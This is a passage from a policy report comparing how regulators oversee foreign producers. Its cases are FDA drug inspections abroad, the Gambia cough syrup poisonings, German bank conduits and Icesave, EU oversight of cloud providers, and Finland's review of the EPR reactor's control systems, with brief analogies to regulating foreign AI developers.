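In 2023 the FDA carried out roughly one inspection for every three plants in India, every four or five in the United States, and every five or six in China, so foreign plants are not necessarily inspected less often. But foreign inspections are easier to disrupt. They fell by 94% between 2019 and 2021, as the pandemic stopped travel, while domestic inspections fell by 56%. The missed inspections probably mattered, because a study of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, found that longer gaps between them were associated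 with poorer compliance, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The foreign offices have not solved the problem, because the FDA struggles to staff them. In June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in China and four of the seven in India were vacant. Officials blamed some of the difficulty in filling the China posts on pandemic restrictions and staff worries about the country's security laws. But even in 2019, before the pandemic, investigators in the foreign offices carried out only about 11% of foreign inspections. Staff based in the United States did most of the rest, and the agency was losing them too. From October 2021 to June 2024, it hired 105 investigators into its general US pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number. In March 2026, the FDA told GAO that it was still trying to fill vacancies.

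Mutual recognition agreements with European regulators let the FDA use their inspection reports in place of some of its own visits, much as a host regulator can rely on a foreign approval. The agreements have covered Germany since 2017 and Switzerland since 2023. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal year 2025 counts 368 routine inspections recognised in the European Union and 25 of all kinds in the United Kingdom, but none in China or India, although since 2020 the FDA has been able to recognise inspections that European regulators carry out there. So far the agreements seem to save the FDA trips to plants that already have a capable regulator nearby, which frees inspectors for other places but gives the agency no new information about Chinese or Indian factories.

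Foreign plants have also usually had more time to prepare for inspections. Inspectors normally visit American plants without notice, but they have often given foreign plants weeks of warning and relied on them to provide a translator. In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced visits in India and China, counting visits with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced. By May 2024 it had started 94 in India but only 16 in China, where visa rules and new security laws slowed it down. It sent two inspectors on each of these visits for safety, although most earlier inspections had needed only one.

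In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would use unannounced inspections more widely abroad. It said it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, despite the advance warning. This suggests that foreign plants need attention, but it does not show how much surprise helps, because it does not compare unannounced inspections with announced ones. The trial should give a better answer because it is meant to compare about 250 of each, but in 2024 officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

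If inspectors had visited Changzhou unannounced in 2007, they might have discovered the poor checks on suppliers, but without a better test they would still have missed the contaminant.

### The Gambia's poisoned cough syrups

The contaminant in the Gambia, diethylene glycol, was an old one that chemists knew how to detect. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 26 July 2022 a children's kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital told the health ministry about a cluster of kidney failure cases. By 12 August, 30 of the 37 children with reported cases had died.

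On 7 September the ministry told the public to stop using paracetamol syrups, and on 16 September, the day a team from the CDC arrived, it did the same for promethazine syrups. On 4 October, ten weeks after the specialist's warning, it banned imports from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian manufacturer. Tests that the ministry arranged with the WHO found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, chemicals used in antifreeze, in four of Maiden's syrups. The first heparin recall had come more quickly, within two weeks of the first report to the FDA.

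*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports 82 cases and 66 deaths. The government later put the death toll at 70 or more. In interviews, families said that 37 of 63 sick children had taken a suspected syrup, compared with 16 of 258 other children from the same villages. The figure of 37 may be too low, because many parents in the earlier investigation could not remember which medicines they had given.

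Diethylene glycol killed 107 people in the United States in 1937 and has caused at least fifteen major outbreaks of poisoning since, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*. Manufacturers sometimes substitute it for more expensive ingredients. When syrups from India were linked to the deaths of 70 children in the Gambia, the country had no laboratory that could check imported medicines, and a government inquiry called urgently for one. Africanews' *Four Indian medicines responsible for 70 child deaths in Gambia* (2023) reports that the inquiry also found importers had never registered the syrups with the Medicines Control Agency. The health minister announced the dismissal of the agency's head and blamed a pharmacist for approving the import without enough checks, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Gambia*.

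The Indian regulator was much closer to the factory and did not stop the syrups either. Its inspectors went to Maiden in October 2022, after the deaths. *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by the Gambian news outlet Malagen, reports that the firm could not produce logs for the equipment used to make and test the drugs, and that the inspectors accused it of giving false manufacturing and expiry dates. They ordered it to stop production. An earlier visit might well have found the same problems. India began requiring government laboratory tests for exported syrups only in June 2023, and Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India* noted that India still had no such rule for syrups sold at home.

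Distance seems to have played a small part in these deaths. A laboratory in the Gambia could have detected diethylene glycol without anyone travelling to India, and the agency could have refused unregistered products at the port. The country lacked money and equipment, and its officials failed to enforce an existing rule. Distance mattered mainly because the Gambia had to depend on India to supervise the factory.

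The Gambia has since arranged for medicines to be checked both before and after shipment. In June 2023 it appointed a Mumbai company to inspect and test every shipment before it left India (BusinessLIVE, 2023). In 2024 the Medicines Control Agency tested 281 products after shipment, and about 22% failed, including 55 of the 247 from India. *Gambia* (Touray, 2026) takes these figures from the agency's annual report, which is inconsistent about the total number of failures. A medicine can also fail a quality test without being poisonous.

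In June 2026 President Adama Barrow opened a national laboratory for testing food and medicines, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The following month allAfrica reported that government auditors could not tell whether the agency had followed the recommendations from the investigation into the deaths. The agency had not given them the investigation's report, and said it had never received a copy.

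## American mortgage securities and Icelandic savings accounts in Europe

A laboratory can detect poison in a syrup wherever the syrup comes from, but there is no equivalent test for a bundle of mortgages or a savings bank. Both are safe only while borrowers keep paying and lenders or depositors do not all want their money back at once. A supervisor has to judge them largely from documents, some of which may be in another country. Such supervision failed badly twice in Europe in 2007 and 2008. German banks lost billions on companies they had filled with foreign mortgage securities, many of them American, and more than 400,000 British and Dutch savers found that the supervisor responsible for their bank was in Reykjavik.

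### How German banks held foreign mortgages

The American agencies that supervised mortgage lenders were the closest thing to a home regulator for American mortgage securities. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, was in the position of a host regulator. It was also the home regulator of the German banks that bought the securities, so it could demand any document those banks had.

Two of the banks were IKB, a medium-sized lender to industrial firms, and Sachsen LB, Saxony's public regional bank. Both used *conduits*, companies that a bank sets up and manages but keeps off its balance sheet. A conduit buys long-term assets such as mortgage securities. It pays for them by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, debt usually due within 30 days, and repays each batch by selling the next. Investors accept a low return on the paper because the bank promises to repay them if the conduit cannot.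 *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) puts the amount of this paper outstanding in January 2007 at more than $1.2 trillion, which exceeded the stock of US Treasury bills. American money market funds were among the main buyers.

Under the capital rules of the time, a bank that bought €100 million of securities directly would typically have needed €8 million of its own money to absorb losses. If a conduit bought them instead and the bank backed the conduit with a *liquidity line*, German rules required no capital. If the securities pay 5.2% a year and the commercial paper that funds them costs 5%, the bank earns €200,000 a year without tying up any capital. But if investors stop buying the paper, the bank has to find €100 million within weeks. If it can raise only €97 million by selling the securities, it loses €3 million, or fifteen years of profit.

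The capital charge was zero because a liquidity line was legally conditional. The bank had to pay only while the conduit's assets were still performing, whereas an unconditional guarantee required full capital. The condition hardly mattered in practice, because highly rated assets take a long time to lose their ratings and the conduit's commercial paper fell due long before that. Acharya and Schnabl cite earlier research that found no bank-sponsored conduit whose liquidity line had lapsed before investors were repaid.

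Sachsen LB managed its largest conduit, Ormond Quay, through a subsidiary in Dublin. In July 2007 about 38% of Ormond Quay's assets came from the United States, less than its reputation suggested, and 22% came from Britain. Nearly four-fifths of the assets were residential or commercial mortgages, and all the assets had the top rating from at least one agency. Ormond Quay's equity was about 0.3% of its assets.

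Saxony's public audit office, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof, examined the bank's collapse in *Landesbank Sachsen Girozentrale* (2009). It found that the bank's capital market business grew from about €13 billion at the end of 2002 to €41 billion in mid-2007, on core capital of €1.4 billion. Ormond Quay accounted for €17.3 billion of that business. As a safeguard, Ormond Quay's guidelines called for selling securities whose price fell to 97% of the original. Selling the whole portfolio at that price would have lost €519 million, which the auditors believed the bank could not have survived.

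### What German and American supervisors understood

BaFin described the weakness two years before it became a problem. An accounting firm carried out a special audit of Sachsen LB for BaFin from October 2004 to April 2005, following up on one from 2002. The firm found no documentation from which an outside expert could have identified all the Dublin deals and judged their risks. BaFin warned that the bank was funding long-term assets with short-term debt, that it could run out of cash in a market crisis, and that its business model depended on markets never seizing up.

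The warning had little effect. The audit had left out Ormond Quay, probably because it was still fairly small. In June 2005 the bank's credit committee approved a liquidity line large enough for the conduit to grow to €43 billion, almost three times Saxony's annual budget. According to Saxony's finance ministry, the bank reported in October 2006 that it had dealt with all the audit's findings, and a representative of the German central bank confirmed this. BaFin had foreseen how the bank could fail but never limited the size of the business. The Irish Times' *Blame for German bank collapse lies a lot closer to home* reports that on 24 August 2007 BaFin's president, Jochen Sanio, told a closed meeting of bankers that there was a "shatteringly large discrepancy" between the bank's equity and the assets it managed in Dublin.

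BaFin seems to have learned of IKB's emergency from another German bank. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 October 2008 on State aid measure C 10/08* (2009) records that on 27 July 2007 this bank told BaFin it would withdraw a credit line. IKB had promised €8.1 billion of liquidity to its conduit, Rhineland Funding, and had set nothing aside for it. BaFin announced that it would close IKB unless others took over the risk. By 29 July the state development bank KfW, IKB's largest shareholder, had agreed to do so, with help from the German banking associations. IKB also turned out to have subprime investments outside Rhineland. Losses were first estimated at €3.5 billion, but by August 2008 the total, including expected losses, was about €10.3 billion on a portfolio of €18.3 billion. BaFin could have found out how much IKB, a Düsseldorf bank, had promised its own conduit without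 better contacts in America.

American supervisors could see more of the mortgages. The Saxon auditors reprint a letter of 23 September 2005 from the Mortgage Insurance Companies of America, a trade association, to the federal banking agencies. The association cited a survey in which one of those agencies had found looser lending standards for the first time in the survey's eleven years, and warned that lenders relying on securitisation could run short of cash if the market unexpectedly dried up. The insurers had an interest in saying so, since many borrowers were taking out a second mortgage to avoid buying mortgage insurance. But the agencies had similar concerns, and had issued guidance on home equity loans that May. They followed it with guidance on riskier first mortgages in autumn 2006.

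American regulators did not foresee how far the trouble would spread. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said he did not expect significant spillovers from subprime mortgages to the wider economy or the financial system. Yet American regulators had thought harder about conduits than most. The energy company Enron had used off-balance-sheet companies to hide its debts, and after it collapsed in 2001 they reconsidered the capital rules. In July 2004 they settled on a capital charge one-tenth of the normal one, and the market for conduits' commercial paper then grew rapidly.

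In the terms used for medicines and AI, American supervisors were closer to the hazard and German supervisors were closer to the exposure. A supervisor with both sets of facts might have worried more. The top credit ratings made it easy for supervisors not to ask for the facts they lacked, although the rating of Ormond Quay's paper depended partly on a guarantee from Sachsen LB, which was itself backed by a guarantee from Saxony.

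Distance from American mortgages does not explain who bought the securities. American commercial banks sponsored the most conduit paper, $305 billion in January 2007, against $205 billion for German banks and $158 billion for British ones. Acharya and Schnabl also estimate that, allowing for size, large German banks were 43 percentage points more likely to have conduits worth more than a tenth of their equity than large banks outside the five main sponsoring countries. American and British banks were both about 28 points more likely, and French banks were no more likely.

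Acharya and Schnabl trace the German excess to a local subsidy. German states had long guaranteed the debts of their regional banks. The European Union ordered the states to stop by 2005, but let guarantees on existing debt continue until 2015. The banks borrowed cheaply before the 2005 deadline, and many apparently put the money into conduits. Because of the guarantees, rating agencies also accepted that fairly small banks could support very large conduits.

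### The Spanish capital rule

In the early 2000s Spain's bank supervisor started to require as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet. The difference is clear for €100 million of assets that would normally need €8 million of capital:

| Rules | Capital needed with a standard liquidity line |
|---|---|
| Germany and Britain, before the Basel II rules | None |
| United States, from 2004 | €0.8 million |
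| Basel II standard approach, adopted from 2006–2007 | €1.6 million |
| Spain | €8 million |

Spanish banks did not set up conduits because they had nothing to gain from them. Acharya and Schnabl find one exception, Santander, which had exposure through its British subsidiary, Abbey National. Portugal may have copied the Spanish rule, and they find no Portuguese bank with a conduit either.

The Spanish supervisor was reportedly worried about a housing boom in Spain and did not want banks to use conduits to add to their exposure. It was not predicting an American crash, and it needed no special knowledge of American mortgages to write an effective rule. The rule rested on a fact the supervisor could check in Spain: a bank that promises to repay investors bears the risk, whatever company holds the assets. The evidence is only descriptive, though, and Acharya and Schnabl call their wider argument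 about weak regulation a conjecture. The rule also did not protect Spain from its own housing crash, and in 2012 the country had to borrow about €41 billion from the euro area to repair its banks.

A similar rule failed in Canada. In 2004 the Canadian supervisor introduced a charge on standard liquidity lines but exempted lines that paid out only in a general market disruption. Most conduits switched to the exempt kind. Moody's and Standard & Poor's considered these lines too weak to protect investors and stopped rating Canadian conduits, although a local agency continued. When investors stopped buying the conduits' paper in 2007, some banks refused to pay, arguing that this was not a general disruption, and their conduits defaulted.

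Saxony's finance ministry and its auditors later disagreed about how much foresight it was reasonable to expect. The ministry said that the whole industry had regarded the business as safe, that BaFin had not prohibited it, and that nobody could expect officials to predict a world financial crisis. The Sächsischer Rechnungshof replied that officials only had to work out how large a market disruption the bank could withstand, not predict a crisis. This argument does not depend on hindsight, because anyone could have compared €41 billion with €1.4 billion in early 2007. Hindsight did, however, allow the auditors to pick out the warnings that had proved correct.

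### Icesave

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, began offering online savings accounts under the name Icesave in Britain in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. When Landsbanki collapsed that October, about 300,000 British savers had £4.5 billion in Icesave, and more than 100,000 Dutch savers had about €1.7 billion. Together, these savers outnumbered Iceland's population of around 320,000.

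Iceland is outside the European Union but belongs to the European Economic Area, which applies most of the Union's market rules. Those rules allowed a bank licensed in one member country to open branches in the others without a new licence. The home country's supervisor was responsible for the soundness of the whole bank. The host country's supervisor shared responsibility for making sure the branch had enough cash. It could take precautionary measures in an emergency, but it could not refuse a branch over doubts about the parent bank.

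Deposit insurance was divided the same way. Rannsóknarnefnd Alþingis' *Deposits in Financial Institutions*, part of the inquiry that Iceland's parliament commissioned into the crash, explains that branches belonged to the Icelandic parent, so Iceland's guarantee fund covered their deposits. A *subsidiary* is a separate company with its own capital and a licence from the host country, whose fund covers its savers. The inquiry notes that a bank could also join the host's scheme to top up its cover if that scheme was more generous. Iceland's fund covered the first €20,887 (roughly £16,000) of each saver's money, and the British scheme covered the rest up to its own limit, £50,000 by the time of the collapse.

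The British supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had good reason to worry about Icesave by the spring of 2008. After British newspapers reported that Icelandic banks were in trouble, savers withdrew about 20% of Icesave's British deposits between February and April. The FSA and Landsbanki discussed turning the branch into a British subsidiary. But the withdrawals ended in late April, and Landsbanki then told the FSA that this was only a medium- or long-term aim, according to Cayman Compass' *Iceland bank meltdown under microscope*. Landsbanki had a reason to delay, since a parent can generally use money from a branch more freely than from a subsidiary. It opened the Dutch accounts in May.

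The Icelandic authorities were no better at protecting savers. Professional Adviser's *Iceland 'missed chance' to protect UK Icesave depositors* reports that the parliamentary inquiry concluded the crisis had become inevitable by 2006, and criticised the authorities for missing the chance to move Icesave into a subsidiary. Iceland was formally responsible and could see the parent bank's loans more clearly, while Britain had most of the savers and at least some of the warning signs. By then, the main problem for regulators in London seems to have been that they lacked power. Distance may still have mattered in 2006 and 2007, when Icesave was growing fast and the FSA was relying on Iceland's assessment of the bank.

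The FSA had faced the same limit with another Icelandic bank. In 2005, before Kaupthing bought the British bank Singer & Friedlander, Singer & Friedlander's former chief executive and others raised concerns about Kaupthing with the FSA. The FSA said it would not interfere with a bank that Iceland regulated. A committee of MPs later noted the FSA's "impotence" with great concern, according to Bridging & Commercial's *FSA branded 'impotent' by MPs*. Once Kaupthing owned a British subsidiary, the FSA could act against that company directly. On 8 October 2008 it decided that the subsidiary should stop taking new deposits, according to a Treasury statement published by Parallel Parliament (2012).

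The government had to use much blunter powers against Landsbanki. On the same day, the Treasury froze the bank's assets under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Government of Iceland (2009) was still protesting about this in a letter to MPs the following April.

British retail savers got all their money back from the compensation scheme and the government, according to the Treasury's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. Institutions were treated differently, and the Treasury Committee recommended compensation for charities but not for local councils (UK Parliament, *Report on Icelandic banks*, 2009). Britain and the Netherlands then asked Iceland to repay the nearly €4 billion that its guarantee fund should have covered, about €12,000 for every Icelander. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in two referendums. In January 2013 the court that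 rules on the European Economic Area agreement for Iceland held that the state did not have to cover the fund's shortfall. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered most of the bill. The affair showed that relying on a home regulator gives little protection if the home country cannot afford the consequences of a mistake.

### Supervisory colleges and local subsidiaries

After the crisis, governments made more use of *supervisory colleges*, standing groups in which the home and host supervisors of an international bank share information and plan for emergencies. European law made them compulsory for many banks operating in several member countries. It also gave host supervisors extra rights to information about "significant" branches.

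A supervisory college can spread knowledge to supervisors who lack it, which would have helped anyone trying to connect American lending standards with German conduits. It would probably have done less about Icesave, because the home supervisor chairs the college and the FSA already knew enough by April 2008 to want a subsidiary instead of a branch. Icesave might not have counted as a significant branch on size alone. One test in the 2009 law was whether a branch held more than 2% of the host country's deposits, and Icesave's £4.5 billion was well below that share in Britain, although a supervisor could also cite the number of customers.

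Requiring a local subsidiary gives the host country real power over a foreign bank. After 2008 British regulators came to expect foreign banks to set up a subsidiary once they held more than a modest amount of insured retail and small business deposits. The American lender Silicon Valley Bank passed that threshold and turned its British branch into a subsidiary in August 2022. When the parent failed on 10 March 2023, the Bank of England could therefore deal with a separate British company, which held about £6.7 billion of deposits. It first planned to put the company into insolvency, but over the weekend it arranged a sale to HSBC for £1, and customers had access to their money on Monday morning. The American authorities protected all domestic deposits but treated depositors at the parent's Cayman Islands branch as ordinary unsecured creditors.

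The sale is good evidence for requiring subsidiaries, but it was a fairly easy test because the British company was solvent on its own books and a large buyer was available. Customers still rushed to withdraw money when the parent got into trouble, so separate capital did not protect the subsidiary's reputation. The British regulator did not need to foresee the American failure. The Federal Reserve, the home supervisor, had found many of the problems and had 31 findings open when the bank failed, but its own review concluded that its staff had not acted forcefully enough.

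A subsidiary protects savers only if the host country can pay them. Landsbanki had one in Guernsey, and its savers had still not recovered a third of their money when Portfolio Adviser's *Landsbanki Guernsey depositors call attention to comments in UK Justice Committee report* appeared, long after British and Dutch Icesave customers had recovered theirs in full. Guernsey had more freedom than Britain to keep the bank out, but not enough reason to do so in time. A review for its regulator by the consultants Promontory Financial Group cites international standards that let a host supervisor prohibit a foreign bank's establishment if the supervision behind it is inadequate. Requiring subsidiaries everywhere would also make it harder for a bank with capital in twenty countries to move it to the one where it is needed.

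### Foreign cloud providers

European financial firms now depend on foreign companies that are not banks. Many run their systems on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and a long outage at one of these companies could stop payments at many banks at once. Before the Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply in January 2025, financial supervisors mostly had to influence cloud companies through banks' contracts with them.

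The Act lets the European supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical, based on how many financial firms depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated nineteen companies, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each has a "lead overseer", which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that withholds information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

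The overseer's recommendations are not binding, but the provider has to say whether it will follow them and, if not, explain why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. That would be hard on the banks, because moving to another cloud takes a long time. The overseer needs the provider's consent to carry out inspections outside the Union, and the foreign government can object to them. The FDA's experience with heparin suggests what might happen to such an inspection when the two sides are in dispute.

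European financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the Union only if the provider sets up a subsidiary in the Union within a year of being designated critical. This changes little for the largest cloud companies, because they already sell to Europe through companies in Ireland and Luxembourg. A subsidiary gives the overseer a legal entity to fine. A bank's subsidiary also brings capital and a balance sheet into the host country, but a cloud company can set up a subsidiary and keep the engineers and software that run its service in Seattle. An AI developer's European office could similarly give a regulator a legal address without giving it much more access to the people who train the models.

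The Act gives financial supervisors a new right to information without requiring them to predict which service will fail. Its threshold is how much banks depend on a service, which supervisors can measure from the banks' registers of contracts. A host regulator can set such a threshold from what it already knows, as with the Spanish capital rule.

### Studies that measure distance

Economists have tested the effect of distance statistically, mostly within the United States, where supervisors work from many local offices under one set of federal laws. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) compares how far companies were from the offices of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, with how often they later had to correct their published accounts. Companies nearby had to make fewer corrections, even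 though the SEC was more likely to investigate them. More investigation should, if anything, uncover more errors, so the result suggests that companies near an office behave better. Kedia and Rajgopal's explanation is that those companies know more about what the SEC enforces.

Companies near an SEC office tend to be in large cities and may differ from remote ones in other ways. Studies of office closures partly avoid this problem, because the supervisor moves while the company stays in place. *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017) finds that after the SEC closed offices, insider trading rose significantly at nearby companies compared with similar companies elsewhere.

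Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, did the same for banks. They compared banks whose supervising field office had been closed by an American regulator with similar banks in the same place at the same time. The banks that lost their local office paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more, all of which raised their risk of failure. They attribute at least part of the effect to distance from the supervisor. A local office makes it easier to collect information that does not appear in a bank's returns. American agencies post examiners permanently inside the very largest banks, but examiners visit most banks only from time to time.

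Supervisors who are close to a bank can also become sympathetic to it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a rule under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank. The timetable is fixed in advance, so neither can choose to arrive when a bank looks weak. The main sample, described in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, covered banks with less than $10 billion of assets from 1996 to 2010, examined every 12 or 18 months. Federal supervisors lowered the same bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then reversed some of these downgrades.

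The state supervisors' lenient ratings do not seem to have reflected better local knowledge than federal supervisors had, because banks whose state supervisors were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to the state agencies' concern for the local economy and to their smaller staffs and budgets. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that supervisors go easy on banks that might later hire them.

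These results can be reconciled because they concern different changes. When an office closes, the same agency supervises the bank from farther away, and supervision gets weaker. When examiners rotate, a different agency takes over, and the one with a bigger stake in the local economy is more lenient. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela examined only office closures, so their conclusion that the benefits of local supervision outweigh the conflicts of interest applies best to a national agency's local staff. On this evidence, the best arrangement may be a supervisor who works near the company but whose employer does not depend on the company's success.

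A regulator of foreign AI models usually has little reason to protect the developer, like the federal examiner, but is far away from it, like the bank regulator after closing its field office. The studies cannot show how large either effect would be across an ocean. The supervisors they covered all had the legal right to enter the companies they regulated, however far away they were, while a regulator of foreign AI often does not.

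Closer supervision also changes what companies attempt. *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026) describes how the SEC promoted six district offices to regional offices in April 2007. The promoted offices gained resources and became more likely to investigate after serious accounting corrections. Companies in their areas manipulated their earnings less, and the volatility of their share returns fell by as much as 4.5%. The companies also cut research and development spending by 6% and produced patents that later inventors cited less often, according to Gies College of Business (2026). Some of the abandoned research may have been wasteful, but the fall in citations suggests some of it was useful.

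## Nuclear reactors designed abroad: Finland, the United Arab Emirates and Japan

A reactor cannot legally operate without a licence from the country where it stands, and that country's regulator can usually stop work at several points during construction. By then the vendor has spent years on a building it cannot move. A host regulator therefore has more leverage over a foreign reactor company than British supervisors had over Landsbanki, and far more than most governments have over a foreign AI developer. Finland used this leverage to make a French company change part of its reactor. Japan, which began its nuclear programme with imported reactors, used it much less, and a parliamentary inquiry later blamed the regulator for part of the Fukushima disaster.

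### The control systems of a French reactor

Olkiluoto 3, on Finland's west coast, was the world's first EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor developed by the French company Areva with Siemens of Germany. The utility TVO signed the contract in December 2003, and the Finnish government granted a construction licence in February 2005. France did not start building its own EPR, at Flamanville, until late 2007. The Finnish regulator, STUK, therefore had to judge a design that no country had yet built, whereas the FDA had foreign experience to draw on with thalidomide.

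A reactor's control systems keep temperature, pressure and power steady in normal operation. Its safety systems take over when something goes wrong, for instance by inserting neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the reaction. The safety systems must keep working even if a control system fails, so engineers try to make sure that no single fault can disable both.

According to the French nuclear regulator, ASN (2010), the Flamanville design divided these jobs between two computer platforms. Teleperm XS, a product for the nuclear industry, protected the reactor in an accident. SPPA-T2000, an ordinary industrial product, ran the plant from day to day but also performed some of the protection functions. Networks connected the two platforms.

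Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear power there at the time, gave the most detailed account of what was wrong with this arrangement. In a 2009 letter to Areva and the French utility EDF, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*, HSE's inspectors called it overly complex and said they had "serious reservations" about letting less important systems send signals, such as permission for a protective action to go ahead, to more important ones. British plants normally let signals pass only outwards from a safety system, so that a fault elsewhere cannot spread into it.

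The letter also shows how heavily the safety case leaned on independence. The companies claimed that Teleperm XS would fail once in every 100,000 times the reactor needed it, and that the SPPA-T2000 backup would fail once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of both on the same occasion is the product of the two:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

That is one in a billion. But suppose a shared fault, such as a corrupted network message, disables both systems once in 100,000 times. The chance of losing both is then at least 10,000 times as high, however reliable each system is on its own.

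HSE also doubted the separate figures. Nuclear standards normally limited the claim for a computer-based protection system to 10⁻⁴. The claim for SPPA-T2000 was at that limit even though, as far as HSE knew, its makers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems. At Sizewell B, Britain's newest reactor, the comparable claim was 10⁻⁷, and one of the two protection systems used hardware instead of software.

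French experts agreed with much of this. In June 2009 the Groupe permanent d'experts pour les réacteurs nucléaires advised ASN, in *Avis relatif à l'examen de l'architecture générale du contrôle-commande du réacteur EPR* (2009), that EDF had not yet shown SPPA-T2000 to be good enough for its safety functions, and that the complex architecture needed extra safeguards. However, the experts were satisfied that the two platforms differed enough in technology, despite some shared industrial history. HSE had been concerned that the same company originally developed both.

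### Who raised the problem first

Finland usually gets the credit, but the order depends on what counts as raising it:

| Date | Regulator | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 or early 2008 | HSE (Britain) | Asks the companies to show that the protection system and its backup are independent |
| Spring 2008 | STUK (Finland) | Raises its concerns with Areva |
| December 2008 | STUK | Threatens, in a letter to Areva's chief executive, to withhold approval |
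| January 2009 | ASN (France) | Asks its expert group to examine the whole architecture |
| April 2009 | HSE | Raises a formal issue that could block acceptance of the design |
| October 2009 | ASN | Tells EDF that it has not demonstrated the safety of SPPA-T2000 |
| November 2009 | All three | Publish a joint statement |

STUK's director general, Jukka Laaksonen, told Areva in December 2008 that he had first raised the issue in the spring, according to the leaked letter quoted in *Safety threat to planned nuclear power stations* (Lean, 2009). Trade press reports dated the Finnish queries to December.

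Britain's HSE asked the question in its *AREVA/EDF EPR Step 2 C&I Assessment*, an early review of the paperwork, and seems to have been the first to ask it. The question was one of many requests for clarification, and HSE accepted the companies' claims as adequate for that stage and let the design go forward. Finland's regulator seems to have been the first to insist on an answer.

ASN, the French regulator and the one nearest the developer, was the last of the three to object formally, but it may not have been the last to notice the problem. French experts reviewed Teleperm XS in 2004 and 2005, before either of the other countries raised the wider problem, although those reviews covered only that platform and not how all the systems connected. French and Finnish regulators had also been meeting regularly about the EPR since 2004, according to Enerzine, a French energy news site, so ASN may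 well have known of the Finnish concerns long before it wrote to EDF.

How far each project had progressed probably explains the order better than distance does. Finland's reactor was the furthest along, so STUK needed the detailed drawings first. Britain was years from building a reactor but had started a review that it meant to finish before construction.

HSE observed that the design followed French custom and standards, and that its questions largely reflected the difference between French and British approaches. For example, British inspectors wanted a probability of failure for each system, which led them to the one-in-a-billion claim. Outsiders can more easily question what everybody at home takes for granted. The question was also a good one by French standards, since ASN eventually demanded changes of its own.

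### What withholding approval achieved

STUK approves the detailed design of the most important structures and components before manufacturing begins. It also sets *hold points*, stages at which work must stop until inspectors agree it can continue. In *Lessons for the next NPP projects*, Laaksonen (2011) said that Areva was not used to this and had not fully understood the Finnish requirements when the project began.

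Even with these powers, STUK had trouble getting information. Laaksonen told Nuclear Engineering International that experts had been talking for almost a year, but STUK still had not received the basic documents, including those showing how the parts of the protection system were connected. He could refuse to approve the design until the documents came, without having to prove that it was dangerous. He warned in his letter that without a proper design he could not see how he could approve the systems for installation, so "the construction will come to a halt".

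Distance from the developer made the work harder. Laaksonen reported that understanding improved significantly when Areva's project managers, who had mostly worked from their home office abroad, moved to the building site. He also complained that the home office had overruled technical views that experts from all the parties had agreed on in Finland. His account gives only one side of a dispute, but it is unusually direct evidence that distance from a developer matters and that moving some of the developer's managers can help.

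Some people had doubted that STUK could manage at all. In Greenpeace International's *European Pressurised Reactor at Olkiluoto 3, Finland* (2005), the British nuclear consultant John Large argued that STUK, a small regulator that had last licensed a new plant in the 1970s, should not have recommended a construction licence after only a year, while the design was still unfinished. American regulators had taken seven or eight years over a comparable reactor. Large feared that STUK would run out of time and staff during construction and have to compromise on safety.

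His client opposed nuclear power, but he was right about the unfinished design, which Laaksonen himself later named as a main cause of delay. But STUK did not relax its demands on the control systems. It accepted Areva's proposed changes in principle in June 2010 but asked for clearer documents on independence. By January 2011 one of the two proposed platforms had failed to qualify under current standards, despite a good record in non-nuclear industry, and Areva had to change the architecture again. STUK approved the overall architecture only in April 2014, and World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture* reported that STUK still wanted more analysis of possible failures.

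Regular production began in April 2023, about fourteen years late, and the plant cost around €11 billion, against a contract price of €3 billion. The control systems were only one reason. When the project was four years behind, Laaksonen also blamed an unrealistic schedule and companies that had forgotten how to build reactors. Still, when a regulator refuses approval, the country waits longer for electricity, and a government in more urgent need of power might have pressed STUK to relax its requirements.

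Some of the faults STUK noticed were unrelated to software. Two sets of emergency diesel generators were supposed to differ so that one problem could not stop both, but their suppliers had separately bought identical air coolers from the same manufacturer. Very cold weather could have disabled both sets, a danger that matters more in Finland than in most places that might buy an EPR.

### Reviewing one design in several countries

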